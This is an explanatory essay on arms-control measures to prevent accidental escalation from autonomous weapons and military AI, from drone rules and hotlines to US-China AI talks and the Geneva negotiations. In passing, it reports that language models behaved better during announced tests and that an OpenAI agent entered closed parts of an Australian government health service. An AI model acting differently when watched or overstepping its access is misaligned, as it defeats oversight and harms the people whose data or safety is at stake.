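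CNAS also suggests that a state could simply announce that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired on first. If every state did so, nobody would have a reason to start shooting. But this assumes that the craft detect attacks correctly. Suppose each of two drones wrongly detects an attack in 1 encounter in 10,000. With 10,000 encounters a year, one of them would open fire by mistake about twice a year, and the other would then correctly detect an attack and fire back. A rule that a threatened drone must leave would be safer. It would also be less risky than it sounds, since a drone that gets away too slowly has no crew on board to be killed.

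Another proposal is to mark uncrewed craft with paint, lights or radio signals that show how much they do on their own. These marks would be hard to verify. When a fighter pilot tilts the aircraft to show the missiles under its wing, the other pilot can see that they are there, but a light that means "a person is controlling this" doesn't prove that a person is. Many systems also switch between modes, and CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal. Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft, so owners may also have reason to avoid marks that show a craft has no crew.

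States could instead keep autonomous craft out of certain places, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. Each side can easily see whether a drone has entered a zone, but if the ban covers only autonomous drones, the drone's owner can claim that a pilot was controlling it remotely. A ban on all uncrewed craft would avoid that argument. Governments would find it hardest to agree on a ban where it is most needed, such as in disputed waters, because withdrawing drones can look like giving up a claim to the area.

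### Notice of tests

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement since 2005, but it covers only ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles like the one India fired by accident.

Advance notice of a launch can't prevent a false alarm if it doesn't reach the people watching for missiles. Norway told Russia and other countries in advance about a scientific rocket launched in January 1995. The message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

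States could notify their rivals before they test a swarm of drones near a border. Notice of a software test would be less useful, because a rival sees nothing that it might misread. For software, CNAS suggests that states publish how they test military AI without revealing the results. This might help other countries avoid accidents, but it might also help them build better weapons. A government has to decide whether it would rather face a rival whose AI works or one whose AI fails unpredictably. Schelling thought it could be in a country's interest to improve an enemy's warning system, and the same reasoning applies to AI that identifies aircraft or detects missile launches, but much less to AI that finds targets.

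### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

A promise that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons looks like the easiest agreement to reach, since most nuclear-armed states have already said this about their own forces. President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that such decisions must stay with people, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Volny.centrum.cz on the later talks in Shenzhen.

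Such a promise rules out a machine that launches by itself, like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments. But CNAS points out that without automatic retaliation, a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might launch too early on a doubtful alarm, a danger that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system may have reduced.

CNAS would add a ban on uncrewed submarines and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. A submarine's crew can refuse an order or notice that something is wrong, as Arkhipov reportedly did. The ban would not cover missiles, since they don't return after launch. As of 2021, CNAS knew of no state that had deployed an uncrewed submarine or bomber with nuclear weapons, which makes a ban easier to agree on.

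The 2024 agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information leaders receive beforehand. People made every decision during the false alarm that reached Brzezinski, and an AI system could produce an equally convincing false alarm without breaking the agreement.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese statement light on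 details.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover testing advanced models before release and preserving human control. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, a day before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for the next summit, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report or what would happen after a report, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

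The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. If the threshold is low, officials will receive many trivial reports and may stop reading them carefully. But a government may spend the first hours of a real emergency deciding whether it qualifies if the threshold is high.

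A government also can't report an accident it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered parts of an Australian government health data service that were closed to the public. The Australian government learned of this only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If the company took three months to tell its own government, that government could not use the hotline to explain the intrusion while the other state was trying to find out who was responsible.

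The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not publicly settle the questions about thresholds and staffing. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super", but did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When Vladimir Putin joined the two leaders, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

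The two governments describe the summit's outcome on military AI differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a person should be involved in launching any major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Volny.centrum.cz noted that the Chinese account mentioned no limits on military systems.

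It is unclear whether Bessent's version would let a commander approve a whole operation or require confirmation of each strike, a question raised on Volny.centrum.cz. If approving the operation is enough, a single approval could have covered every target that American forces hit in Iran on the first day of the war, including the school in Minab. The rule also would not have stopped the plan to board the Chinese ship, because people had ordered it. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

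Some incidents may also not clearly belong to either channel. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's AI models, while the planned memorandum concerns the armed forces. If a software fault caused an American naval drone to ram a Chinese coastguard ship, an officer might not know which channel to use. The details are still open, so the two governments could each name one duty office to handle both kinds of call.

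The agreements are still useful, because officials who have met several times are more likely to pick up the phone. The yearly naval meetings after 1972 worked partly because the same kinds of people kept coming back. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that the two sides could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. He considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

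### The talks in Geneva

Many other governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have discussed one for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because states banned those weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

The convention's latest five-yearly review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference did not settle the main dispute, which is whether the instrument should be legally binding, and the experts will make a recommendation on it (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The experts had already agreed on elements that such an instrument might contain, according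 to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty had wanted more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee in October. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

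Russia has long argued that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary. The United States has also resisted a binding treaty and prefers voluntary standards such as its own *Political Declaration*. Both voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so either can block a protocol there, and Human Rights Watch accuses some states of using this rule to prevent progress. Supporters could negotiate somewhere else, as states did for the treaties that banned landmines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China never joined those treaties, and an agreement without them would do little about accidents between major powers.

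The kind of treaty the Red Cross wants would mainly protect civilians. It might also reduce accidental escalation, because weapons with unpredictable effects are also dangerous in a crisis. It would not cover software that only advises people, such as the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo.

### What can a rival check?

Software is much harder to verify than missiles, because inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph their silos. A government that opened its code to a rival would reveal how to defeat its weapons, and it could install a different version soon after the inspectors left. Inspectors could test a system instead of reading its code, but the system might behave better during an announced test, as Chupilkin's language models did.

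CNAS observes that other countries can see whether a drone follows agreed rules even if they can't see its programming. Suppose a state's drones come too close in one encounter out of ten. After 30 encounters, its rival has a 96 per cent chance of having seen this at least once. A state could still program its drones to behave well in peacetime and switch to other rules in a war. But an incidents agreement is meant to stop accidents before a war, so it can work without settling what would happen once a war began.

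Records can help after an accident if a rival trusts them. To ease suspicions of forgery, each side could lodge a digital fingerprint of every drone's log, a short code calculated from the file, with a neutral party at the end of each day. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents, but changing a single letter of the log would produce a different code. A government that later released the log could therefore prove that it had not altered it since that day. The rival would still have to trust that the log was genuine when the fingerprint was made, and there might be no log to release if the drone sank.

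| Measure | What a rival can check | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Whether anybody answers | The caller may be lying, or nobody may pick up |
| Rules on distance and manoeuvres | Nearly everything, by watching | A state may want its manoeuvres to look dangerous |
| Off-limits areas | Whether a drone enters | The states dispute who owns the area |
| Notice of launches | Whether the launch matches the notice | The notice may not reach the radar crew |
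| Marks on uncrewed craft | That a mark exists, not that it is true | Owners may gain by lying |
| People decide on nuclear launches | Almost nothing | A frightened state may secretly automate |
| People take part in major operations | Almost nothing | "Major" is undefined, and speed may win battles |

CNAS is not very worried about states cheating on an agreement to keep people in control of nuclear launch decisions, because most states would sign only if they already planned to do so. This is reasonable as an argument for signing, since the United States would not become safer by automating its own launches if Russia had secretly automated some. Russia's cheating would still put American cities at risk from a Russian false alarm.

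Ordinary combat is different, because a force that drops human approval may be able to shoot first. Submarine captains in the First World War had a similar incentive. Prize law required them to surface and warn merchant ships before attacking, which exposed the submarines to gunfire, and the rules collapsed. If each government suspects that the other will stop requiring human approval once a war begins, both have a reason to prepare for that, and neither can see the other's preparations.
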